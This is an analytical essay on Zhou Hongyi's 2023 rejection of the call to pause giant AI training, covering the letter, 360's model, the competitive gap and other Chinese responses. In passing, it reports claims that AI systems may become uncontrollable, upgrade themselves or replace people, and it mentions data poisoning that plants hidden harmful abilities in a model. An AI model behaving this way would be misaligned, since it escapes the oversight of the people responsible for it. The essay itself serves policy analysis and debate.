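# Zhou Hongyi's response to the 2023 call to pause giant AI training

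## The pause letter and Zhou's position in March 2023

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese technology entrepreneur who founded and chairs the cybersecurity company 360, also known as Qihoo 360 and 360 Security Technology. On 30 March 2023, he wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, against a proposal that AI laboratories stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The proposal, which had become international news the day before, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with technological risks to humanity. Its best-known supporter was Elon Musk. Zhou answered that failing to develop the technology was the greatest security risk, and that China had to catch up.

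The dispute was about large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. The American company OpenAI had brought them to a wide public with its chatbot ChatGPT, and in mid-March 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4. Two weeks later, Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called GPT-4 the most powerful AI system ever released and reported that it had led researchers to expect AI to surpass humans much sooner than they had previously thought.

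### The demand and the reasons for it

The central demand of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, before the public uses it.) The letter calls for a pause that is public, that outsiders can verify, and that includes every key actor. If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, it calls on governments to impose a moratorium.

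The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use those months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research would continue, with more of it going into making existing systems accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Developers would also help policymakers build up regulation much faster, including new authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

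The institute wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and an early study of the same model. It said laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked, without attaching probabilities, whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and develop minds that might one day replace people. It concluded that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only once they could justify their confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, with a stronger justification for larger effects. OpenAI itself had written that independent review before training, and a limit on the growth of computing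 power, might become important at some point, and the institute replied, "That point is now".

On the day of the first reports, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how verification would work. The Future of Life Institute addressed the definition on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers accept the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold, but it named no figure. On verification, it offered little beyond repeating that someone should track large pools of computing power.

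The institute set out the limits of its proposal most clearly in the same answers. The halt would apply to "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train something beyond GPT-4, not to AI research in general or to products already on the market. The institute conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that the competing companies would at least use the time to agree on a safer way to proceed. It believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain experiments drew up rules for resuming the research safely.

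One of the questions bearing directly on Zhou was whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute answered that nobody "wins" by launching systems that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months is too short to catch up anyway. It gave no calculation for the six-month claim. Whether that claim held for China depended on how far behind Chinese developers were, and Zhou had been publicly estimating that gap.

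### Signatories and dates

The letter made headlines because of Musk, who was then chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter and had cofounded OpenAI. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Steve Wozniak, cofounder of Apple; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. At least three researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind also signed, but Perrigo found no OpenAI employees on the list. The signatories also included a prominent Chinese figure, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was the lead drafter of a set of AI ethics principles issued in Beijing, so opinion on the letter did not divide neatly by country.

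The institute's staff, not Musk, wrote the letter, in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations. According to the institute, the other signatories learned of the text only when asked to sign. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) therefore overstates Musk's role by calling it "Musk's open letter".

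The list of signatories grew from more than 1,000 names on 29 March, by Perrigo's count, to 27,565 by 5 May, according to the institute. Some of the early signatures were false. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Pirate Wires that those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were fakes, and that the institute had removed them. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the list also named China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter, though neither had agreed to sign.

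Accounts also disagree about when the letter came out. The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated 22 March 2023, and Asia Business Daily uses that date. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023), written on 30 March, describes the letter as a day old, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023), published by the institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. An embargo probably explains the gap. The Future of Life Institute had circulated the text under one while it gathered signatures, and somebody shared it on social media too early. The 29 March date matters more for Zhou, who replied eight days after the date on the document but only one day after the international press reported it.

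### Zhou and 360 before the letter

Zhou came to AI from computer security. 360, founded in 2005, built its business on antivirus software, a web browser and a search engine. Yicai Global (2023) reported that the company expected a net loss of 2.5 billion yuan (362 million dollars) for 2022, with revenue down about 13 percent to 9.5 billion yuan.

Zhou was promoting ChatGPT-like systems weeks before the call for a pause, while also warning about their dangers. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reports his February prediction that ChatGPT would probably develop a kind of self-awareness that would threaten the human race within two to three years. He also warned of a danger closer to his own trade, hackers who were already using the chatbot to write phishing e-mails. Yet he did not recommend caution. He said the technology would decide whether China caught up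 or fell behind over the next decade, and that China should fully support work on it.

In March, Zhou took the subject to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body. Jiemian News' *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* identifies him as a member of the CPPCC's 14th National Committee. The CPPCC does not make law, but its members submit policy proposals, and it meets each March alongside the national legislature. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* calls the two meetings the most important annual event on China's political calendar.

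Zhou explained his proposal in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新* (Peng 2023), an interview with the China Securities Journal. He argued that China should study both the Americans' technology and how they had organised the work. In his view, OpenAI had concentrated on research, models and algorithms, and owed its success to Microsoft's engineering strength and feel for products. He therefore wanted China to create its own "Microsoft + OpenAI" by pairing large technology companies with leading research institutions, so that research results would reach users and their feedback would improve the models. He also wanted the state to back several long-term, national-level open-source projects for large models.

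The rest of the package had little to do with language models. Zhou asked local governments to include digital security centres for cities in their development plans, and he asked for support for online software services for small businesses. 360 already worked in both areas, so his recommendations overlapped with the company's interests. He was open about this, telling Peng that the centres would enlarge the market for digital security.

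Zhou's AI proposal was restrained by the standards of that session. ChinaTalk's survey includes Zhu Song-Chun, a computer scientist at Peking University, who wanted the state to treat artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind) as it had treated "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Qi Xiangdong, head of Qi An Xin, a security company that split off from 360, focused instead on the danger that ChatGPT might enable people who could not read code to become hackers.

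Within two weeks of recommending such models, Zhou announced that 360 would build a large language model and release products based on it as soon as it could. He made the announcement in a livestream on 15 March, which Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Reveals Large Language Model Development Plan* summarises. He compared the task to building China's J-10 fighter jet, whose designers could not wait for a finished engine before starting on the fuselage, radar and avionics. He said Chinese companies should likewise look for uses and prepare their data while the core algorithms were still being developed. 360 planned a search engine like Microsoft's new Bing and personal assistants for individuals, online software for small companies, and models with built-in security functions for local governments and large enterprises.

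Ten days later, on 25 March, he spoke at the China Development Forum, which is organised by a research centre of China's cabinet. China Banking News (2023) quotes him as calling GPT, his usual word for the whole class of models, "a new industrial revolution" that mattered more than the invention of the internet. He put Chinese models two to three years behind GPT-4 but saw no insurmountable technical barrier to catching up. He also predicted that between GPT-6 and GPT-8 the models would become conscious, "a new life form", and that humans would face unpredictable security challenges as a result.

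In that speech, four days before the pause letter made the news, Zhou was already combining alarm about later models with a call to catch up, so he did not invent the combination for his Weibo response to Musk. If his estimate of the gap was right, no Chinese company had anything close to GPT-4, and the halt would not have stopped 360 from doing what it had just announced.

### The prototype and the share price

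360 showed its model on 29 March, at a forum on digital security. Zhou told the audience that it was a prototype shown to satisfy their curiosity, not a product launch, and the company had not settled on a name for it. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model* gives the fullest account. The model showed some ability to reason but often got specific questions wrong. When asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina, it answered 100 instead of 102, and it repeated the answer when Zhou prompted it to try again. Zhou compared the model to a child and said that his engineers would take it back to the laboratory.

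Zhou also asked the prototype why training for GPT-5 should pause. Its output gave that day's news that Musk and many technology professionals had called for a six-month halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, because of possible harm to society. A model cannot have learned the day's news in training, so the prototype was presumably drawing on a search engine, which 360 had. The exchange also shows that Zhou knew about the letter when he was on stage, a day before he answered it in writing.

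Zhou said 360 needed to close its gap with GPT-4 within 24 months. He named energy as the greatest constraint on building models of that class.

On 30 March, the day after the demonstration, 360's shares rose by as much as 10 percent, the exchange's daily limit, before closing 2.4 percent higher at 16.85 yuan. Yicai Global attributed the rise to the prototype. However, Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, confirms that Zhou's Weibo post came out the same day, and the daily share price cannot separate the effect of the post from that of the demonstration. Zhou had already shown his own large language model and planned products around it when he told the public that China must keep building such models.

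## What Zhou said on 30 March 2023 and whether the argument holds

### Four reports of one post

Zhou's Weibo post reached English readers through four press reports, two in China Daily, one by Jiang in the South China Morning Post and one in Global Times. None of them prints the Chinese text or translates the whole post, so the wording is the translators' and the order of his sentences is unknown. The shorter China Daily report, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023), only paraphrases the post. The longer one quotes Zhou and also reports remarks by executives at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. Global Times quotes him at some length but does not mention Weibo, so some of the quotations may come from something else he said that day.

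| Claim | Liu | China Daily | Jiang | Global Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause would not hinder China's own models | absent | absent | quoted | differs (see below) |
| China is two years behind GPT-4 | paraphrased | quoted | quoted | paraphrased |
| It is too early to worry about the risks | paraphrased | quoted | absent | quoted |
| GPT will bring an industrial revolution and make countries more competitive | paraphrased | partly quoted | absent | paraphrased |
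| The course of the technology does not depend on anyone's will | absent | paraphrased | absent | paraphrased |
| Not developing is the greatest security risk | paraphrased | paraphrased | absent | quoted |
| GPT-6 to GPT-8 will become conscious | absent | absent | quoted | absent |
| Nobody has a definitive answer to the security challenges | absent | absent | quoted | absent |

The two-year gap is the only claim that appears in all four accounts. Jiang includes Zhou's remarks about conscious machines and his admission that nobody knows how to deal with the danger, but not his argument that failing to develop AI is the greatest risk. The three reports in the state-run China Daily and Global Times include that argument but omit the remarks about conscious machines. Someone who read only the China Daily reports would have thought that Zhou saw little to fear in AI.

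The translations also differ at points where the argument depends on the wording. In Jiang's version, Zhou says that "this" will not hinder China, and Jiang explains in square brackets that "this" means a moratorium. In the Global Times version, he says that the "potential risks" of GPT-5 will not affect China's own model. Jiang's reading fits the occasion better, since Zhou was answering a call for a moratorium. China Daily describes GPT as leading an industrial revolution "whether people are willing or not", while Global Times describes AI's evolution as no longer subject to "individual will". Both phrases probably translate 不以人的意志为转移, a stock phrase in Chinese Marxist writing for historical laws that operate whatever people want.

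### Two years behind GPT-4

Zhou did not explain how he reached his estimate that China was, "in all honesty", two years away from GPT-4. Five days earlier he had said two to three years. In May he made a rough comparison, telling Zhang and Yang (2023), in *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, that if GPT-4 scored 100 points, many Chinese models would score 60 or 70. By June, Jiemian reported, he wanted to take back the two-year figure.

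If the figure was right, Zhou's claim that a pause would not hinder China follows easily, since a developer two years short of the threshold would still be about eighteen months short of it when the six-month pause ended. But if anything, this gives China less reason to oppose the letter, because it could have accepted the pause without slowing its own models.

In the four reports, Zhou did not argue that the temporary threshold might have become permanent. The regulation that the Future of Life Institute wanted would take longer than six months, so the threshold might have stayed in place as a limit that Chinese developers would reach in 2025. That is a reasonable worry about what might follow the pause, but it differs from Zhou's claim that the pause would do China no harm.

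In the longer China Daily report, Zhou also says that China is behind GPT-4 and that it is "therefore" too early to worry about the risks. This conclusion is much weaker. China's lag affects when Chinese companies might build a dangerous model, but it has little bearing on when someone else's model might do harm in China. Propaganda and automated fraud cross borders, and a phishing e-mail written with an American model can reach a Chinese inbox however far behind Chinese developers are. Zhou knew this from his own trade. Shi reports that by February, 360 was already studying how to detect AI-generated attacks automatically. The lag may even make things worse, since Chinese security engineers would have no comparable model of their own to study.

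On the most charitable reading, Zhou was saying only that Chinese developers did not yet need to worry about the dangers of their own models. That is defensible, because the proposed pause covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, but it means Zhou said nothing about those systems.

Even this narrow version had a Chinese critic, Yi Zeng, who had signed the letter. He explained why in an interview with Shen (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. Generative models develop so fast, he said, that a potential risk can become real within weeks, and companies were all planning large models while few discussed how to guard against the dangers. Zeng thought the experimentation had come too early. He considered a six-month pause necessary but too short to work out the risks and prevent them.

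The disagreement depends on how long preparation takes. A country two years behind can wait if developers can make a model safe soon after they learn to build it, but two years is not much time if the work takes years or if nobody yet knows how to do it. Zhou's own words are closer to the second view, because he also wrote that "no one has a definitive answer" to the security challenges AI would bring.

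### A new species by GPT-8

Jiang quotes Zhou's prediction that models from GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species". The only reason Zhou gives in the quotation is an "exponential leap" in the technology. He had explained slightly more in the preceding weeks. In February he argued that ChatGPT's hundreds of billions of parameters (the numerical values adjusted during training) would give it abilities its designers could not predict. According to China Banking News, he said at the China Development Forum that later models might upgrade themselves.

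None of this shows that a model would become conscious. A model can surprise its designers without being aware of anything, and Zhou did not explain how such surprises would lead to awareness. The letter's case rested on systems that nobody could reliably control, whether or not they were conscious. The letter also asked whether society should develop minds that might replace people, while Zhou forecast that a new species would arrive.

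That forecast is hard to reconcile with "too early to worry". The post, as reported, gives no dates, but the pace of OpenAI's releases allows a rough estimate. The first GPT model came out in June 2018, and GPT-4 came three generations and 57 months later, in March 2023. Had that pace continued, GPT-6 would have been due around May 2026 and GPT-8 in the summer of 2029. By Zhou's estimate, China would reach GPT-4's level in the spring of 2025. Chinese developers would then have roughly a year between when their own models began to matter and GPT-6, the first generation he expected to become conscious. In February he had given the same two to three years for ChatGPT to become a threat to humanity and for Chinese chatbots to reach a world-leading level, which left no gap between the two.

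Someone who holds these views could still say that worry is premature because nobody can usefully prepare for a kind of system that does not exist yet. Engineers learn to control a technology by building it and watching it fail. Zhou did not put it this way, but this is a serious argument and would connect his alarm to his advice. However, engineers would still have had plenty to learn from during the pause. The letter allowed research to continue on GPT-4 and less powerful systems, and Chinese companies had two years of building to do before they reached the threshold. The argument works only if the important lessons come from systems more powerful than GPT-4, which are the ones Zhou expected to be dangerous.

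Global Times also quotes Zhou in a more cheerful mood, calling GPT "the greatest tool of this era" and saying that people working with it will become "Homo sapiens 2.0". Calling the same technology both a tool and a species in the making is odd, since a species might have purposes of its own. Perhaps he meant that it would be a tool for some years and something else later. That would explain his enthusiasm about the near term, but it would also mean that each improvement he urged brought the later stage closer.

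### Whether anyone could stop

The claim that AI's evolution is no longer subject to "individual will" is true if it is about individuals, since no single executive could have halted the field in March 2023. The letter's signatories did not assume that one could, and they called for a joint halt. To show that a joint halt was impossible, Zhou needed to argue that no collective decision could hold either. China Daily's wording comes closer to that claim, but none of the four reports includes an argument for it.

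The best evidence for Zhou's argument came from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an organiser of the letter. He told The Guardian (2023) six months later that technology executives had kept working because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". By then, more than 30,000 people had signed, but the most ambitious development had not paused. Tegmark added that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. His account is close to Zhou's argument that people who might prefer to slow down cannot do so alone.

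A race of this kind is a coordination problem, though, and the institute had proposed a joint commitment to solve it. The letter's failure shows that an open letter was too weak to secure that commitment, but it is little evidence of what a law or treaty might do.

Zhou would have made a stronger case by arguing that American and Chinese companies could not trust each other to stop. Any lasting halt would have had to include both, and the letter offered no worked-out way to check that either side had complied. Companies that kept their word would have stopped while others could have carried on undetected. This is a strong objection to the proposal as it stood in 2023, and it does not depend on any law of history. Training a frontier model takes a decision, a large budget and many chips. Governments can in principle monitor all three, and whether they could do it well enough is a practical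 question.

Zhou also assumed that decisions matter when he told China that it must catch up and, three weeks earlier, asked the state to back national projects for large models. Neither the advice nor the request makes sense if human choices have no effect on who builds what. He could answer that the technology will come in any case and that each country can choose only whether it leads or follows. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, made a similar point at Boao on the same day, saying that once technology advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it. But the letter questioned whether the step after GPT-4 had to follow immediately, and did not ask anyone to reverse GPT-4 itself. Replying that the next step will come in any case assumes that the proposal fails.

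### Security in two senses

Zhou's central claim was that the greatest risk to security is "the lack of development". In Global Times he introduced it with "I myself am in the security business", which makes it read as an expert's judgement. But a company like 360 is expert in protecting computers against attack, and his reason for the claim was economic. He argued that GPT will raise productivity and so make nations more competitive, and that China must therefore catch up.

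The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidental harm and security against attack or national weakness, which makes it easy to pass from one subject to the other. Zhou did this in his May interview with Zhang and Yang for the Chinese edition of Global Times. He first said that AI will bring some *anquan* challenges, and gave the example of poisoned training data, which can leave a model with hidden harmful abilities. His next sentence was 最大的不安全是不发展AI, literally "the greatest un-*anquan* is not developing AI". This ranks both dangers on one scale, although poisoned data can harm a model's users in any country, while a failure to develop AI leaves one country weaker than its rivals. He then asked for more support, understanding and tolerance for companies that build large models.

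The line also resembles an official formula. Xi (2014), in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, told a summit in Shanghai that for most Asian countries "development means the greatest security". Zhou's sentence expresses nearly the same idea in the negative. The reports don't show whether he intended the echo, though a member of a national advisory body would very likely have known the phrase. Xi was speaking about living standards and regional peace, and he also called security "the precondition for development", a point missing from Zhou's post as reported.

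Chinese policy has since given that second half more weight. *理论视野下的安全与发展*, by Jie, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, describes how the Communist Party made coordinating development and security part of the guiding thought for its next five-year plan in October 2020. Jie counts mutual reinforcement as only one of three possible relations between the two. A government that sets out to coordinate two goals presumably expects them to conflict at times, and Zhou's slogan doesn't allow for that.

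Zhou was not alone in conflating the two senses. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that Beijing was giving AI safety a higher priority while still tying it to geopolitical competition and technological progress. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that the state's idea of safe AI is in key respects unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals remain central to it. "Safety" can therefore also cover the security of the Party's rule, which neither the letter nor Zhou's post discussed.

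As an answer to the letter, Zhou's argument fails on his own numbers. He would have had to show that six months without training beyond GPT-4 would do more harm to national strength than it might prevent from accidents and loss of control. By his own account, China would lose nothing in those months. The letter had not asked China, or anyone else, to give up developing AI. Zhou also expected a new species and thought that nobody knew how to deal with it, so he could not easily treat the risks as small.

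Zhou's position is stronger beyond the six months of the pause. *A Reshaped World?*, a post-ChatGPT analysis by scholars at Huaqiao University, argues that leadership in AI will help decide how power is distributed among states, through productivity, control of information and the ability to set technical standards. A country without strong models would then have little say over the rules for everyone's models, including safety rules. Zhou's profession suggests another argument, which he did not make in the post. Defenders facing AI-written attacks will probably need similarly strong AI to detect them. Here the two senses of *anquan* do coincide, since the same models would strengthen the country and protect ordinary users from harm. Both arguments favour building Chinese models up to the level of GPT-4, which the letter would have allowed. They favour going further only if rivals and attackers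 do too, which a joint pause was meant to prevent.

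## Who would have gained from a pause, and how others answered

A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped only the few leading laboratories and let the rest keep working. Critics soon accused the people calling for a pause of wanting time to catch up. Zhou does not seem to have made this accusation in 2023. It does not appear in any of the four reports of his Weibo post, or in any of his known interviews and posts from March to June 2023. He may still have made it, since few Chinese web pages from those months are still easy to find.

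In October 2026, he made the opposite charge in *周鸿祎谈AI*, an interview with Liu Xiangming (2026) for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. He said that leading American companies wanted strict regulation partly to keep latecomers from catching up, and compared them to nuclear powers eager for non-proliferation. Chinese scholars had also begun to suspect the leaders' motives. After the American company Anthropic called on the major laboratories in June 2026 to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before the call.

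The two charges apply to different measures. A cap on the most powerful training runs slows the leaders, whereas expensive safety requirements are easier for a rich leader to meet than for a newcomer. The 2023 letter called for a cap first and regulation afterwards, so in principle it could have helped those behind for six months and then the leaders for much longer.

### Musk's processors and his new company

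In 2023 the suspicion fell mainly on Musk. On 11 April, the news site Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, for a project at Twitter. *剛呼籲暫停AI研發半年,馬斯克被爆狂買GPU籌備AI項目*, an article from the Chinese financial news service 格隆匯, repeats Insider's report that the chips were for one of Twitter's two data centres and that the project involved a large language model. It contrasts Musk's public call for a pause with this work behind the scenes.

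In mid-April Musk said he would launch a competitor to ChatGPT, "just weeks" after he had called for a halt, according to the headline of Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). On 12 July he announced a new AI company, xAI. Two days later he said it would try to build a "good" artificial general intelligence as an alternative to those of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023).

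Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, thought it too early to call Musk a hypocrite over the GPUs, because the letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and nobody yet knew what Twitter was building. That is fair, but Musk may still have been acting in his own interest. A project starting from nothing would probably have stayed below that threshold during the six-month pause anyway, so he could have complied with the letter and still gained on OpenAI.

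Musk's later account makes a deliberate scheme less likely. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June, and explained that he had wanted to put his view on record. If he expected no pause, he could not have been counting on a six-month advantage. However, he said this after the call had failed, and signing may still have helped him by casting his competitors as reckless.

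Other signatories also had companies to consider. Besides Mostaque of Stability AI, Kahn lists Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI laboratory Conjecture. But thousands of signatories had no competing model, so a wish to catch up with OpenAI cannot explain why they signed. The letter's claims about uncontrollable systems have to be judged separately from the signatories' motives.

In *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, Das (2023) extended the charge to China, arguing that it shared an "ulterior motive" with Musk. According to Das, Musk had fallen behind OpenAI, and Chinese developers would find it extremely hard to build anything better than GPT-4 because they were cut off from the latest processors. Das also cited as a sign of weakness that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had backed out of a public showing of its chatbot Ernie.

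This shows that Chinese companies were behind, as Zhou himself had said, but not that they wanted a pause. The Chinese supporters Das names are two academics and two founders of small companies. One of the academics, Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong, mainly wanted to give teachers a semester to work out how students should use ChatGPT. Das quotes no Chinese official or developer of a large model in favour of stopping, and the companies that stood to gain from a pause opposed it.

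### What six months would have changed

Zhou's estimate of the gap allows a rough calculation of that gain. Suppose that the leaders are at GPT-4's level when the pause begins, that Chinese developers are 24 months behind, and that both normally make one month of progress per month. The leaders stop for six months, then resume at their old speed. The Chinese developers keep training throughout because everything they build is below the threshold. The table shows each side's position in months of progress relative to GPT-4.

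| Months since the start | Leaders, no pause | Leaders, with pause | Chinese developers | Gap, no pause | Gap, with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −24 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | +6 | 0 | −18 | 24 | 18 |
| 24 | +24 | +18 | 0 | 24 | 18 |

Chinese developers reach GPT-4 after 24 months with or without a pause, so Zhou was right that a pause would not hinder them. But with a pause, their distance to the frontier shrinks by a quarter, from 24 months to 18, even though they do nothing differently.

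The result depends on several simplifications. The leaders might use the pause to stockpile chips and ideas and then move faster; if they made up half of the lost time, the final gap would be 21 months. Chinese developers might also slow down if they were learning from new American models, because they would have nothing new to learn from for six months. The 24-month estimate may also have been too high. Jiemian reports that Zhou withdrew it in June, saying that Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, in many respects and were closing in on GPT-4 much faster than expected. If the true gap was 12 months, the same pause would have halved it. Only developers less than six months behind would have reached the threshold during the pause and had to stop too.

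### Schmidt and Zhou on opposite sides

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review in early April that he opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He thought the dangers might be worse than people were saying, and he wanted companies to meet as soon as possible to agree on guardrails, because he expected the government's response to be clumsy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who left Google that spring to warn about AI, also thought a pause made no sense, since the research would then happen in China.

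On the numbers above, Schmidt was right that a pause would have narrowed the gap, even if every laboratory in the world had obeyed the letter, because only the leaders were near the threshold. The Future of Life Institute was also right that six months was too short for China to catch up, since 18 months of the lead would have remained. Their real disagreement was over whether time to prepare was worth cutting the lead from 24 months to 18.

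Meyer raised a different objection to Schmidt's argument. On 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would require companies to pass an official security assessment before offering such systems to the public. Meyer expected this to hold back Chinese companies already short of advanced chips, and doubted that the threat from China was a solid argument against a pause elsewhere. His point has some force, but the assessment would apply before public release, while the pause concerned training. The rules would have cancelled China's relative gain entirely only if they had stopped Chinese progress for the full six months.

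If Schmidt was right, Zhou should have welcomed the pause, or at least kept quiet while his American competitors stood still. Zhou never explained why he did not, but his reported words suggest a reason. He judged China's position by its distance from GPT-4 and by the productivity such models would bring, and by that measure the pause gave China nothing. He may also have worried that a famous letter calling the technology dangerous could make Chinese officials and customers more cautious, even if it did not restrict what Chinese engineers could train. The draft rules appeared less than two weeks after his post, and in May he was asking for more tolerance for companies that build large models. He may also have preferred the leaders to keep going, since a follower can copy what has worked for them, and he had told China to study the Americans closely.

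Zhou's commercial interest fits the second explanation best. He had shown 360's prototype the day before, and a company about to sell a large model benefits when the public believes that the country urgently needs one. This is a good reason to check his claims against other evidence, particularly the claim that it was too early to worry, but it does not make them false. The same holds for Musk. Both men trailed OpenAI and were preparing their own models, yet Musk signed the letter and Zhou rejected it, so little can be inferred from commercial interest alone.

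### Other answers from China

Other Chinese executives also favoured moving ahead. At the Boao Forum on 30 March, Du Lan of iFlytek said that companies like hers were "not willing to see a stop or slowdown" in the technology behind GPT-4, though China Daily also quotes her calling for more work on safe and controllable AI. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much, but he was speaking about business strategy and may not have had the letter in mind. Both companies were building language models, so they had the same kind of interest as 360.

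Jin Xianmin, who researches quantum communication at Shanghai Jiaotong University, opposed the letter, telling Global Times that human civilisation should be able to move forward and that nobody should call a halt to technological progress. This objection would apply to a pause in any technology, however dangerous, and Jin did not say why AI development was safe enough to continue.

South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* describes specialists in mainland China and Hong Kong who thought progress was "too fast". Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University shared this worry and said, according to Das, that people had expected to have decades before AI grew beyond their imagination but now had only a few years.

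Yi Zeng gave the most developed case for signing. He thought six months was too short, but told Shen that any period of preparation was much better than none. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. Most of his examples were immediate problems, such as fabricated information that destroys social trust and people handing decisions to tools that cannot bear responsibility for them. He did not believe that current models understood anything, and described them as information processing that only looks intelligent. Zhou wanted to press on even though he expected a new species within a few generations, so their disagreement about the pause did not come from different estimates of how intelligent AI would become.

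Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University interviewed for the same newspaper, took a position between the two. He admitted the technology was moving unusually fast, but thought governments were responding in good time, and he praised the draft rules for requiring reliable training data, labels on AI-generated content and liability for harm. He suggested controlling AI strictly in high-risk fields and lightly in office work and entertainment.

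China's state-run press also published differing views. Four days after reporting Zhou's post, China Daily ran an opinion column, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), which called for "a suspension button" for giant AI systems and described it as the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable.

Some of the arguments against the letter had nothing to do with national rivalry. Andrew Ng, a prominent American machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to innovation and competition. He also thought six months would make little difference, because he expected human-level AI to take decades. He considered a loss of control unlikely and wanted attention to go to bias, lost jobs and concentrated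 power. Most of these arguments were unavailable to Zhou because they conflicted with his own forecasts.

### A survey of 566 people

Zeng and three colleagues made the only attempt at the time to measure Chinese opinion. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, gives the results of an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered by 4 April.

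| Answer to the call for a pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Support a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

The shares add up to about 93 percent, and the researchers do not account for the rest. They add the first two groups together to get 33.04 percent for some kind of pause, which puts supporters ahead of opponents by about 14 people. Without that addition, opponents are ahead by about 18. Neither lead is large enough to mean much. The last answer also mixes people who would have liked a pause that worked with people who rejected the whole idea.

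The respondents also did not represent the Chinese public. Of those surveyed, 92 percent already knew about giant AI models and 85 percent had used products based on them. The researchers do not describe how they recruited respondents, and Zeng had signed the letter, which may have affected who answered. Still, the survey is good evidence that informed Chinese opinion was divided and that Zhou did not speak for all of it.

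Respondents agreed far more on regulation. Almost 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, including about 83 percent of those who opposed the pause. Of these respondents, 86 percent expected further work on large models to be good for society. Opponents said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that a real stop was impossible, or that large models were overrated. One called the letter "just a show", but the researchers' summary of the objections does not include the charge that the signatories wanted to catch up.

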